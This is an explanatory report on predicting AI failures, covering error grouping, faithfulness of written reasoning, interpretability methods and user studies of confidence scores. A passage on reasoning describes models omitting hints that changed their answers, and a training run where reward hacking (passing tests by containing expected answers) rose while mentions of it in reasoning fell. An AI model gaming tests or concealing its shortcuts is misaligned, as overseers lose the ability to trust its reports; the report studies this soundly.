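Developers can also look for patterns in a model's errors without explaining its predictions. They group similar errors and identify what the cases in each group have in common. In 2022, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, which turns each image into a list of numbers, groups images with similar contents and similar errors, and describes each group in words. In tests on 1,235 known failure groups, it found 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

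A group is useful only if people can work out what its pictures have in common. In 2023, Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups found by two such programs and asked them to guess where an object detector failed. The programs gave some benefit over a simple baseline, but people struggled to form a correct hypothesis from a set of pictures. A group of misread street scenes might share poor light, wet roads and distant pedestrians, and any of these could be the cause. With only 15 participants, the study was too small to establish how large the benefit is.

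*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, deals with this problem by testing each suspected feature. Suppose the feature is a famous director's name, which a film-review classifier may treat as a sign of praise. *UNMASK* first compares the classifier's errors on negative reviews with and without the name. If the classifier labels 60 of 200 reviews with the name as positive (30%), but only 100 of 1,000 without it (10%), the difference is far too large to be due to chance. *UNMASK* then alters the texts to test whether the name causes the errors.

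The second step is essential when a shortcut and a genuine sign occur together. At the first hospital in the ward-tag example, the tag model and the sign model make the same errors, so neither the first step nor grouping the errors could tell them apart. Erasing the tag from a scan would distinguish the two models.

Simple experiments have found important shortcuts in models without using any explanation of how the models work. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite models that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers discovered that the models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues think explanations could make such discoveries less dependent on luck, but only if the explanations are falsifiable and reproducible and predict new failures. They criticise heatmaps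 because these often describe behaviour without providing a testable claim.

### Written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in prose, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations seem much better than heatmaps because anyone can read them. A reader can test them by using them to predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

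In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. The explanations, from models including GPT-4, often led people to predict an answer the model did not give, and more plausible explanations did not make the predictions more accurate. Current models are far more capable, so the error rates may have changed, but the finding about plausibility is a reason not to judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds.

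Another test is to plant a hint and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not what had prompted it. These models are now old, but the test design is good because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

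How developers train a model can also affect what its reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on a recent model, including an analysis of a small training run that wasn't part of any released product. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests because it contains the expected answers. A penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

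According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

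At the start of that run, the reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten of the hacks, which would have been very useful to a developer looking for them. In a similar run where the reasoning was left out of the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that grading the reasoning caused the decline, and that developers can avoid it by not grading the reasoning. A hospital or bank that buys a finished model usually can't check whether the developer graded it.

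## Predicting failures from a model's internal workings

Researchers who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can study the computation that produces its answers. If the critics of confidence scores are right, someone who understands that computation should be able to predict when the model will fail in new conditions.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They identified steps behind its correct answers to familiar questions, then altered the questions and checked whether the model still carried out those steps.

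### Checking the steps behind an answer

One of their tasks gives the model a price range and asks whether an item's price falls within it. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that a similar model does this by checking separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. The model answers yes if the price passes both checks.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. Huang and colleagues searched these numbers for the part that holds the result of each check. Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether an $8 item costs between $5 and $12, and no when asked the same about a $15 item. The researchers copy part of the model's internal state from the $15 question into its processing of the $8 question. If that part holds the result of the upper-limit check, the model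 should now answer no to the $8 question, even though the question's text hasn't changed.

They fitted this search to 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly. The search located the lower-limit check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit check in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. The swaps also suggested that when an item was too cheap, the model answered no without using the upper-limit check.

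The researchers could then predict whether a new answer was right. Suppose someone writes the prices with a £ sign, and the model says that a £15 item does not cost between £5 and £12. The researchers copy the result of the upper-limit check from this question into several familiar ones where the answer is yes. If those answers change to no, the model has probably used its usual method, so its answer to the new question is probably right. If they stay the same, the "no" came from somewhere else and is less trustworthy. The score is a simple proportion:

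score = swaps that give the expected answer / all swaps

If the model gives the expected answer in nine of ten swaps, the score is 0.9. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation. It works without examples of wrong answers, which helps when a model rarely makes mistakes, but it requires running the model again for every swap.

### Results on familiar and altered questions

The other four tasks were picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. In each task, half of the test answers were right.

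Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with confidence scores based on token probabilities and with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal numbers. An ordinary probe uses the numbers from a convenient place, such as the last token of the question, without a theory of what those numbers do in the model.

On familiar questions, knowing the mechanism made little difference. Counterfactual simulation had an average AUROC of 0.90 across the five tasks, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary probe. Using the best confidence score for each task gave an average AUROC of 0.81.

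The researchers then made two changes to each task that should not affect how to solve it, such as adding typing errors or rewording the request. These are the AUROCs for seven of the ten changes. The confidence column gives the best of the four versions they tried.

| Task and change | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
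| Name that appears once, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

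Another experiment shows that a confidence score can predict errors less well than counterfactual simulation when the questions are harder for the model. The prompt for the city task contained two examples of cities with their countries. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model named the right country for other cities 89% of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. When both examples came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72%. The AUROC fell to 0.74 for that confidence score but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

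Part of the advantage comes from choosing which parts of the model to examine. A probe trained on the parts that held the steps of the model's solution had an average AUROC of 0.78 on altered questions, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary probe. Many internal numbers predicted correctness on familiar questions, but few still did after the questions changed. Those few were mostly the ones that affected the model's answers.

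*FailSAE* (2026), a study of failure prediction in models that process images and text, points out that unfamiliar inputs don't necessarily lead to errors, and that models also fail on familiar ones. Llama was still right 91% of the time with the new currency sign, so a cautious user who distrusted every unfamiliar question would check about ten right answers for every wrong one.

These results are good evidence for the critics' claim, because confidence scores did worst on the altered questions, and knowledge of the mechanism helped most there. But the benefit depended on how much the researchers knew about the mechanism. They had a full account of how the model does the name task, and the AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.997 when the names were Chinese. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to international law, they knew only how the model picks an option from a list. The AUROC rose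 from 0.770 to 0.810 on the altered exam questions, and on familiar ones counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence scores.

This is a problem for high-stakes uses. When people know a complete method for solving a problem, as with the price ranges, they can write an ordinary program that never makes a mistake. They need AI for problems such as reading scans, where nobody can write down the full method. Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge still helps, and that some important tasks have a simple structure. For example, their method could check whether a model that writes medical records had retrieved the right entries from a patient's data.

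### Predicting which rule a model will follow

A developer choosing a model wants to know how it will generally handle new questions before anyone asks them. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied this with 270 very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They trained each one to judge sequences of brackets. For example, "(())" is properly nested, but "())(" is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

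In the training data, every sequence was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing symbols, so a model could get all of them right by checking the nesting or just by counting. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences. As in the ward-tag problem, no one could tell from that accuracy which rule each model had learned.

Li and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Sixty-six models accepted all of them, as a model that only counted brackets would. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%. Another 18 accepted a sequence if it began with an opening bracket. They must have used a different rule on the familiar sequences, because this one would accept half of the invalid ones.

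To predict these differences, the researchers looked at attention heads, the components that set how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. They used only familiar sequences to identify heads that singled out the points where a sequence had closed more brackets than it had opened. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested sequences. Of the models that rejected most of these sequences, 68% had such a head.

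Looking inside a model was most useful for designs nobody had tried. When Li and colleagues predicted a model's rule for a combination of settings they had left out, the heads gave an AUROC of 0.73, which is far from conclusive, but the number of layers and the training settings gave only 0.54, little better than chance. For combinations they had included, the settings predicted the rule better than the heads did (0.95 compared with 0.85), so a developer might not need to look inside the model.

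It was weaker still in a second experiment, in which 79 larger models turned statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" instead. The reported figures imply that 45 of the 59 models (76%) with a relevant head usually followed the correct rule, as did 8 of the 20 (40%) without one.

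### Predictors that are not causes

Heads can predict the nesting rule without helping to carry it out. Li and colleagues tested the heads' role by forcing them to draw equally on all earlier tokens. In bracket models with one type of head, this weakened the rule, as it would if the heads helped carry it out. In models with the other type, it strengthened the rule, so those heads had been weakening the behaviour they predicted. In the models that formed questions, removing the relevant heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

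Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. An anaesthetist could find that link useful even though dyeing a patient's hair wouldn't change the response. Similarly, a head can show that a model has learned to track nesting even if that head doesn't apply the rule.

Huang's team also found that some internal numbers in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computed them easily whether its answer was right or wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly reports that the features that respond most selectively to something in the text often aren't the ones that most influence the output.

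Any sign that predicts failures is enough to forecast them, but someone who wants to repair a model needs to know the cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that accurate prediction doesn't establish a mechanism that anyone could manipulate. For example, a developer who tried to remove the nesting rule by disabling the wrong heads would have strengthened it.

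Relying on a sign without knowing why it works is also risky. In the bracket models, a quarter of the heads of one type switched to a different pattern on the new sequences, so a sign can fail under a distribution shift just as a shortcut can. Li and colleagues also needed many similar models to confirm that their sign worked, but a hospital with one model from one supplier has no similar models to compare it with.

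Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose a score that a developer can compute for each model separately. A circuit is the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. If a classifier recognises dogs with much the same circuit in photographs and cartoons, and uses a different circuit for horses, it should have a better chance of recognising dogs in sketches. Their score is

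score = average similarity of circuits for the same category − average similarity of circuits for different categories

where each comparison is between two styles of picture. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.5. Across 48 image classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on a new style was 0.88. The best of three measures that compare only the models' internal numbers reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues prove that such measures can't tell apart two models that produce the same numbers by different routes, one of which may be much less robust.

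They also prove that their score will rank models correctly if there are enough styles to compare, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which they checked only with experiments. A developer could also use the similarities for each category to see which categories are most at risk. That comes closer to finding a failure region than a single score for the whole model does.

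### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues argued that developers should treat interpretation as part of evaluating a model. Ordinary tests summarise what a model has already done. Interpretation could help developers locate the source of a known fault, detect a bad method behind good answers, and predict failures that nobody has seen. To do this, its claims must be falsifiable (some experiment could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold across repeated studies and different kinds of input) and predictive.

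Lee and colleagues illustrate the standards with a model that translates English into Spanish. English sentences often don't specify a doctor's gender, but Spanish translations usually must. Suppose all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, and one unit in the network is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The unit might respond to doctors or to men, and nobody could tell which from this data. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two. If the unit responds to doctors, it will be active for that sentence, and the model may wrongly use a masculine word for her.

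Many interpretations fail this sort of test. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that converts a model's internal numbers into features that people can often name. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found using chat conversations. It no longer worked when other researchers repeated the analysis with ordinary web text.

None of the four families of methods that Lee and colleagues rate meets all three standards. Probes come closest, with a pass for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Attention patterns fail all three, which seems too harsh given the bracket experiments. In those experiments, researchers used attention patterns to make falsifiable predictions about models they had set aside, and the predictions often came true. But those models were tiny, and the results were much weaker when the task was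 forming questions.

### Stronger models

Huang and colleagues tried counterfactual simulation on models with up to 13 billion parameters. On the largest, the method reached an AUROC of 0.88 for familiar city questions, compared with 0.65 for the best confidence score. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it needed too much computing power. Confidence scores reached 0.90 on that model, so it's unclear how much counterfactual simulation could have improved on them.

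A study of a commercial model comes closer to what critics have in mind. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, but it keeps a running count of characters and estimates how much space is left. The researchers used their understanding of this mechanism to find where it would fail, and identified sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. However, predicting line breaks is a narrow task, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now far behind the leading models.

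A 2026 competition is testing whether similar predictions are possible for difficult mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes 180 olympiad-level problems in which a program can change details such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved correctly and must predict whether the model would still solve it after such changes. In the organisers' early tests, altered problems could systematically mislead leading models, including GPT 5.2.

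The organisers' first results favour confidence signals over a probe of the model's internal workings, but the difference could be due to chance. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted correctly 58% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning did so 69% of the time, with margins of error of 7.5 and 10 points respectively. Guessing would give 50%. The organisers also used an ordinary probe without first working out how the model solves the problems, so this is not a test of Huang's approach. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website lists the competition's workshop for 11 December 2026.

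Mathematical problems suit this research because anyone can generate new versions with known answers. Counterfactual simulation would be harder for a hospital to use on scans. The hospital would need a theory of how the model reaches a diagnosis, a set of familiar scans with confirmed diagnoses, and access to the model's internal numbers. A supplier that won't even release token probabilities is unlikely to give it that access.

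*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), lists poor performance under distribution shift as the main limitation of methods that study a model's mechanism. It also rates their scalability as medium to low, because researchers have to test a model's components one after another.

### A better score or an account of why

A doctor using a system with counterfactual simulation would still see only a number beside each answer. Huang and colleagues measured how well this number separates right answers from wrong ones. They didn't measure its calibration, so a score of 0.9 can't be assumed to mean a 90% chance of being right.

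A model's internal numbers can also be used to predict a failure without explaining it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), Mahato and Ren detected signs of imminent failure inside a model that controls a robot, even when the robot's surroundings looked different from usual. These signs could be enough to stop the robot in time, but an engineer wouldn't learn from them what was about to go wrong.

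Making a model's internal evidence readable doesn't necessarily make its failures easier to predict. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a version of the name task. A classifier that used 768 raw internal numbers predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.929, while one that used 100 readable features from a sparse autoencoder reached 0.927. The readable features might still help a developer understand the failures, but they wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check any better than the raw numbers would.

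Counterfactual simulation is different because researchers need some account of how the model works to build it. Yet they could not predict from that account where the model would fail. Knowing that the model checks a lower and an upper limit gives no reason to expect errors from a new currency sign, which Huang and colleagues discovered by testing one. Their method could give a warning about an answer once the model had produced it, which helps a user more than a developer looking for failure regions. A developer could run the method on many kinds of unlabelled question and look for groups with low scores, but would still have to think of the groups.

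The method also assumes that the model's usual way of solving the task is a good one. Suppose the second hospital in the ward-tag example applied the method to the tag model. The model would still detect every tag, so copying its internal state into familiar scans would always give the expected result. Every answer would get a high score, including the half that are wrong. But a developer would have to discover that the model relies on the tag before building the score, and that discovery alone is a reason not to send the model to the second hospital.

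## Experiments in which people see confidence scores

A doctor who sees a confidence score usually knows things about the patient that the system doesn't. She may have examined him, or learned that he often forgets his pills. To make the best decision, she has to combine the score with her own judgement, and she can do this badly even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved this for decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. Suppose a system scores each patient's chance of benefiting from a treatment as either 40% or 60%. Before seeing the score, the doctor has either low or high confidence that the treatment will help. The four combinations of score and confidence are equally common. A patient who benefits gains 7 points of health and one who doesn't loses 13 through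 side effects, so treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of benefit is above 13/20, or 65%.

| Score | Doctor's own confidence | Actual chance of benefit | Average result of treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 10% | −11 |
| 40% | High | 70% | +1 |
| 60% | Low | 60% | −1 |
| 60% | High | 60% | −1 |

The score is perfectly calibrated, because the patients scored 40% include equal numbers with a 10% and a 70% chance. The doctor's judgement is also informative, because the treatment helps 65% of the patients she is confident about and 35% of the others. This could happen if she has noticed a symptom that matters a lot for patients with the lower score and not at all for those with the higher one.

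The best policy is to treat only the patients with a score of 40% about whom the doctor is confident. But she would then be treating patients with the lower score and turning away patients with the higher one, despite being equally confident about both. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational doctor wouldn't do this. If she treats one patient, she also treats any patient for whom the score or her own confidence is higher and the other is no lower. Under that rule, she can't treat the patients who gain 1 point without also treating an equal number who lose 1. Over 1,000 patients, the best policy gains 250 points, while no policy that follows the rule does better than treating nobody, which gains zero.

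Their Theorem 3 states that there are infinitely many situations like this one, but it doesn't establish how common they are. "Rational" is also a strong word for the rule, since a doctor with records for all four groups would be right to break it. But few doctors have such records, and one without them would naturally assume that a higher score is a better reason to treat.

### Matching the score to the user

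Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose aligning scores with the user's own confidence, meaning that the outcome never becomes less likely when one rises and the other rises or stays the same. The example violates this condition because, among patients the doctor is confident about, the chance of benefit falls from 70% to 60% as the score rises.

Multicalibration, which corrects scores within many groups, produces alignment if the groups are defined by the user's own confidence. In the example, the doctor would enter her judgement first. The system would then raise the scores of patients she is confident about from 40% to 70% and lower the scores of those she doubts from 40% to 10%. She could then treat everyone scoring above 65% and gain the full 250 points.

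Approximate alignment gives a weaker guarantee. If the chance of the outcome never falls by more than α where it should stay level or rise, some policy that trusts higher scores more comes within

α × (benefit of treating the right patient + 1.5 × harm of treating the wrong one)

of the best policy, per patient. With the original scores, α is 0.1, so the formula allows a loss of 0.1 × (7 + 1.5 × 13), or 2.65 points. The actual loss is only 0.25, so the guarantee can be quite loose.

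The remedy also requires doctors to commit to a judgment before they see the score, and developers need past cases in which doctors did so. A doctor who says "high" more readily than her colleagues might need separate corrections.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in an existing dataset of 15,063 judgements by 471 people in the United States. The tasks were to date paintings, identify cities from photographs, detect sarcasm and guess whether someone earned more than $50,000. Alignment was nearly perfect for the cities task and worse for the others. The cities task was also the only one in which people with advice separated the two possible answers better than the system's scores did alone. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

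*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later experiment that varied alignment within a single task. The 703 participants played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. An AI system then gave its probability that the card was red, and the player could change the guess. The probabilities were calibrated, so when the system gave 69%, the card was red about 69% of the time. But some piles with that score had more than 69% red cards, and others had less.

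For one group of about 100 players, the researchers chose the visible cards so that the redder piles looked less red than they were, and the less red piles looked redder. This made the system's scores poorly aligned with the players' confidence. A second group saw a fair sample and a third saw one with the opposite bias, and alignment was much better in both. When players first guessed the less likely colour, those in the better-aligned groups finished with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often. Yet the poorly aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three (0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090).

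Developers can't choose what users already know, so a fourth group is a better test of the remedy. These players saw the same kind of misleading sample as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers corrected the scores using data from 302 other people. The correction cut the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about two points. The evidence for that gain was weak in rounds where the player's first guess was wrong.

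Alignment may also help users learn when to rely on a score. Suppose a doctor has four levels of confidence and a system can give 100 different scores. Without alignment, a 62% score might be a weaker reason to treat than a 61% score, so she may have to learn what to do for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only needs to learn the score above which to treat at each of her four confidence levels, and every patient she sees helps her find one of these cutoffs.

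Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measured the cost of learning as the total loss over *T* cases compared with using the best policy from the start. They proved that, for any way of learning, there are situations in which this loss grows at least in proportion to

√(|H| × |B| × T)

where |H| is the number of levels of the user's confidence and |B| is the number of possible scores. With perfect alignment, they found a method whose loss grows no faster than √(|H| × T × log T). Going from four possible scores to 100 makes the first expression five times as large and doesn't change the second. When they tried the method on data from the card game and the earlier tasks, it could still do better than one that didn't assume alignment, even though alignment was imperfect.

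These results assume that the user always finds out what the right decision would have been. That is realistic for a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic while waiting for a laboratory test. But a doctor who decides against an operation usually can't find out whether it would have helped.

### Exaggerated scores and lost trust

People often give good advice too little weight. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time, but only 49.8% of their own answers were right after they saw its predictions. Each extra point of confidence they had beforehand cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%.

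If people underuse advice, overstating a system's confidence might improve their decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this with the same four kinds of task, about paintings, cities, sarcasm and income. Participants answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. The researchers trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, and used it to work out how much to exaggerate the confidence.

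They then recruited 50 people for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, with 50 people each, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

Participants probably improved because the advice was more accurate than they were. People working alone dated 64% of the paintings correctly, while the advice was right about 90% of the time. Someone who adopted the advice in a random half of cases would be right 77% of the time, and someone who adopted it in a random 70% would be right 82% of the time. The gains were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was only a little better than the participants.

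By the same arithmetic, if the advice were right only half the time in a new setting, adopting it in 70% of cases instead of 50% would lower accuracy from 57% to 54%, because people would follow more of its mistakes. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerated scores can mislead users, and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study how people respond once they discover that confident advice can be wrong. In each of 60 rounds, a player saw a question, a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence. The player judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then saw whether the judgement was correct. The researchers invented the facts behind the questions, so players had little except the confidence to go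 on.

In ordinary rounds, the system was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. One group saw only ordinary rounds. Another saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more ordinary rounds. The players who saw the confident errors bet an average of 5 cents and were right in 78% of their judgements, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. After the errors, they won about 4.0 cents a round, while the first group won 5.2. Seeing five right answers with very low confidence also reduced winnings, to 4.2 cents a round, but had less effect on bets.

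Players who saw a larger number of confident errors generally won less. Over the later part of the game, they won an average of 207 cents if they had seen no confident errors, 188 after one, 158 after five and 118 after nine. Confident errors in one subject also reduced bets in others. When the errors were all about trivia, for example, players bet less on mathematics questions too, although the drop was smaller.

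These players were sensible to become more cautious, since five confident errors in a row are good evidence that something is wrong. But the confidence scores were a good guide again afterwards, and players lost money by not using them. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it isn't evidence that distrust lasts for weeks. Players also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a radiologist who had to wait months for a diagnosis might follow confident errors for much longer before becoming suspicious.

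### Doubt expressed in words

People who use chatbots usually see an answer in prose, without a score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence readers had in those answers after reading its prose. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each was right. The questions varied in difficulty, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

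Readers generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models. Scores based on the models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about the models' errors that readers didn't get.

The researchers then had the models write answers of varying length that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers gave lower probabilities when the model expressed doubt. But they also gave higher probabilities to longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them identify errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and the phrase.

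Another analysis included only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the estimates of people who had read ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that developers could give users a more accurate impression by changing a few words. The models tested are now old, but the method would work with any model whose internal confidence is informative.

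Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases, so overriding the model slightly lowered their accuracy.

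Participants would have needed more knowledge to do better, because a confidence score can help people notice a mistake but not correct it. Someone who learns that an answer about physics is doubtful still has to find the right one among three alternatives. Even so, the score can be valuable if the user can pass the question to an expert.

A system's confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was right made less difference (about 5.8 compared with 5.7). Both effects are small, but they give developers who want to align the score with a doctor's confidence a reason to record that confidence before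 she sees the score.

### Errors at low and high confidence

A confidence score can warn users about an error only if the score is low. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate low-confidence errors from high-confidence ones. They asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. Each participant judged 40 people, and those with AI help saw predictions that were correct for 32 of them. Four of the eight errors had confidence scores below the system's average accuracy of 80%, and the other four had scores above it.

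| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and a note that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw scores were less likely to follow wrong answers with low scores. This increased error recovery, because there were only two possible answers and rejecting the wrong one meant giving the right one. But the scores also increased overreliance, because people were more likely to follow wrong answers with high scores.

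Four of the AI's eight errors had low scores and four had high scores. Someone who rejected only the low-scoring errors would have got 36 of the 40 cases right. Participants who saw scores averaged 33, one more than the AI alone. They would have struggled to do much better from the scores, because some right answers had low scores too. If there are two options and a calibrated system is 60% confident, its answer is still more likely to be right. A user can improve on it only by knowing something else about the case, which is why combining the score with judgement matters in the doctor's example.

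Behzad and colleagues estimated the accuracy for similar people with a second model, trained to predict the first one's mistakes. It sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and participants saw how often the AI was right about each group. These figures could help reveal failure regions, but the second model correctly predicted whether the AI was right only 66% of the time. Participants who saw the group figures followed the confident errors slightly less often than those who saw ordinary scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the group figures were misleading for the same four errors.

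*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in 2026, reports a larger contrast. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI system's suggestion labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their choice. Ten of the suggestions were right. The label matched the result for eight puzzles, with high confidence for a right suggestion or low confidence for a wrong one. The label was reversed for seven puzzles, and the other five had medium confidence.

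Advice with matching labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with mismatched labels raised it by only two. When people had first chosen the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion, they gave up their answer about one time in eight if the suggestion had low confidence and about one time in three if it had high confidence. Low confidence also did harm, because people who had started with a wrong answer mostly rejected right suggestions with low confidence, whereas they mostly accepted those with high confidence.

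Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but the word usually describes a whole set of scores. Labels that are high for every right answer and low for every wrong one have perfect discrimination, which no real system achieves. The 20-point and two-point gains therefore come from extremely good and extremely bad signals, and real scores would fall in between. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference could be due to the puzzles.

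Participants hardly noticed which confidence labels were reliable. On a scale from one to four, they rated advice 2.21 for usefulness when the label matched the result and 2.09 when it didn't. The level of confidence affected ratings much more, with 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. A hospital that asked its doctors whether a system's confidence scores were useful would therefore learn little about whether the scores helped them avoid errors.

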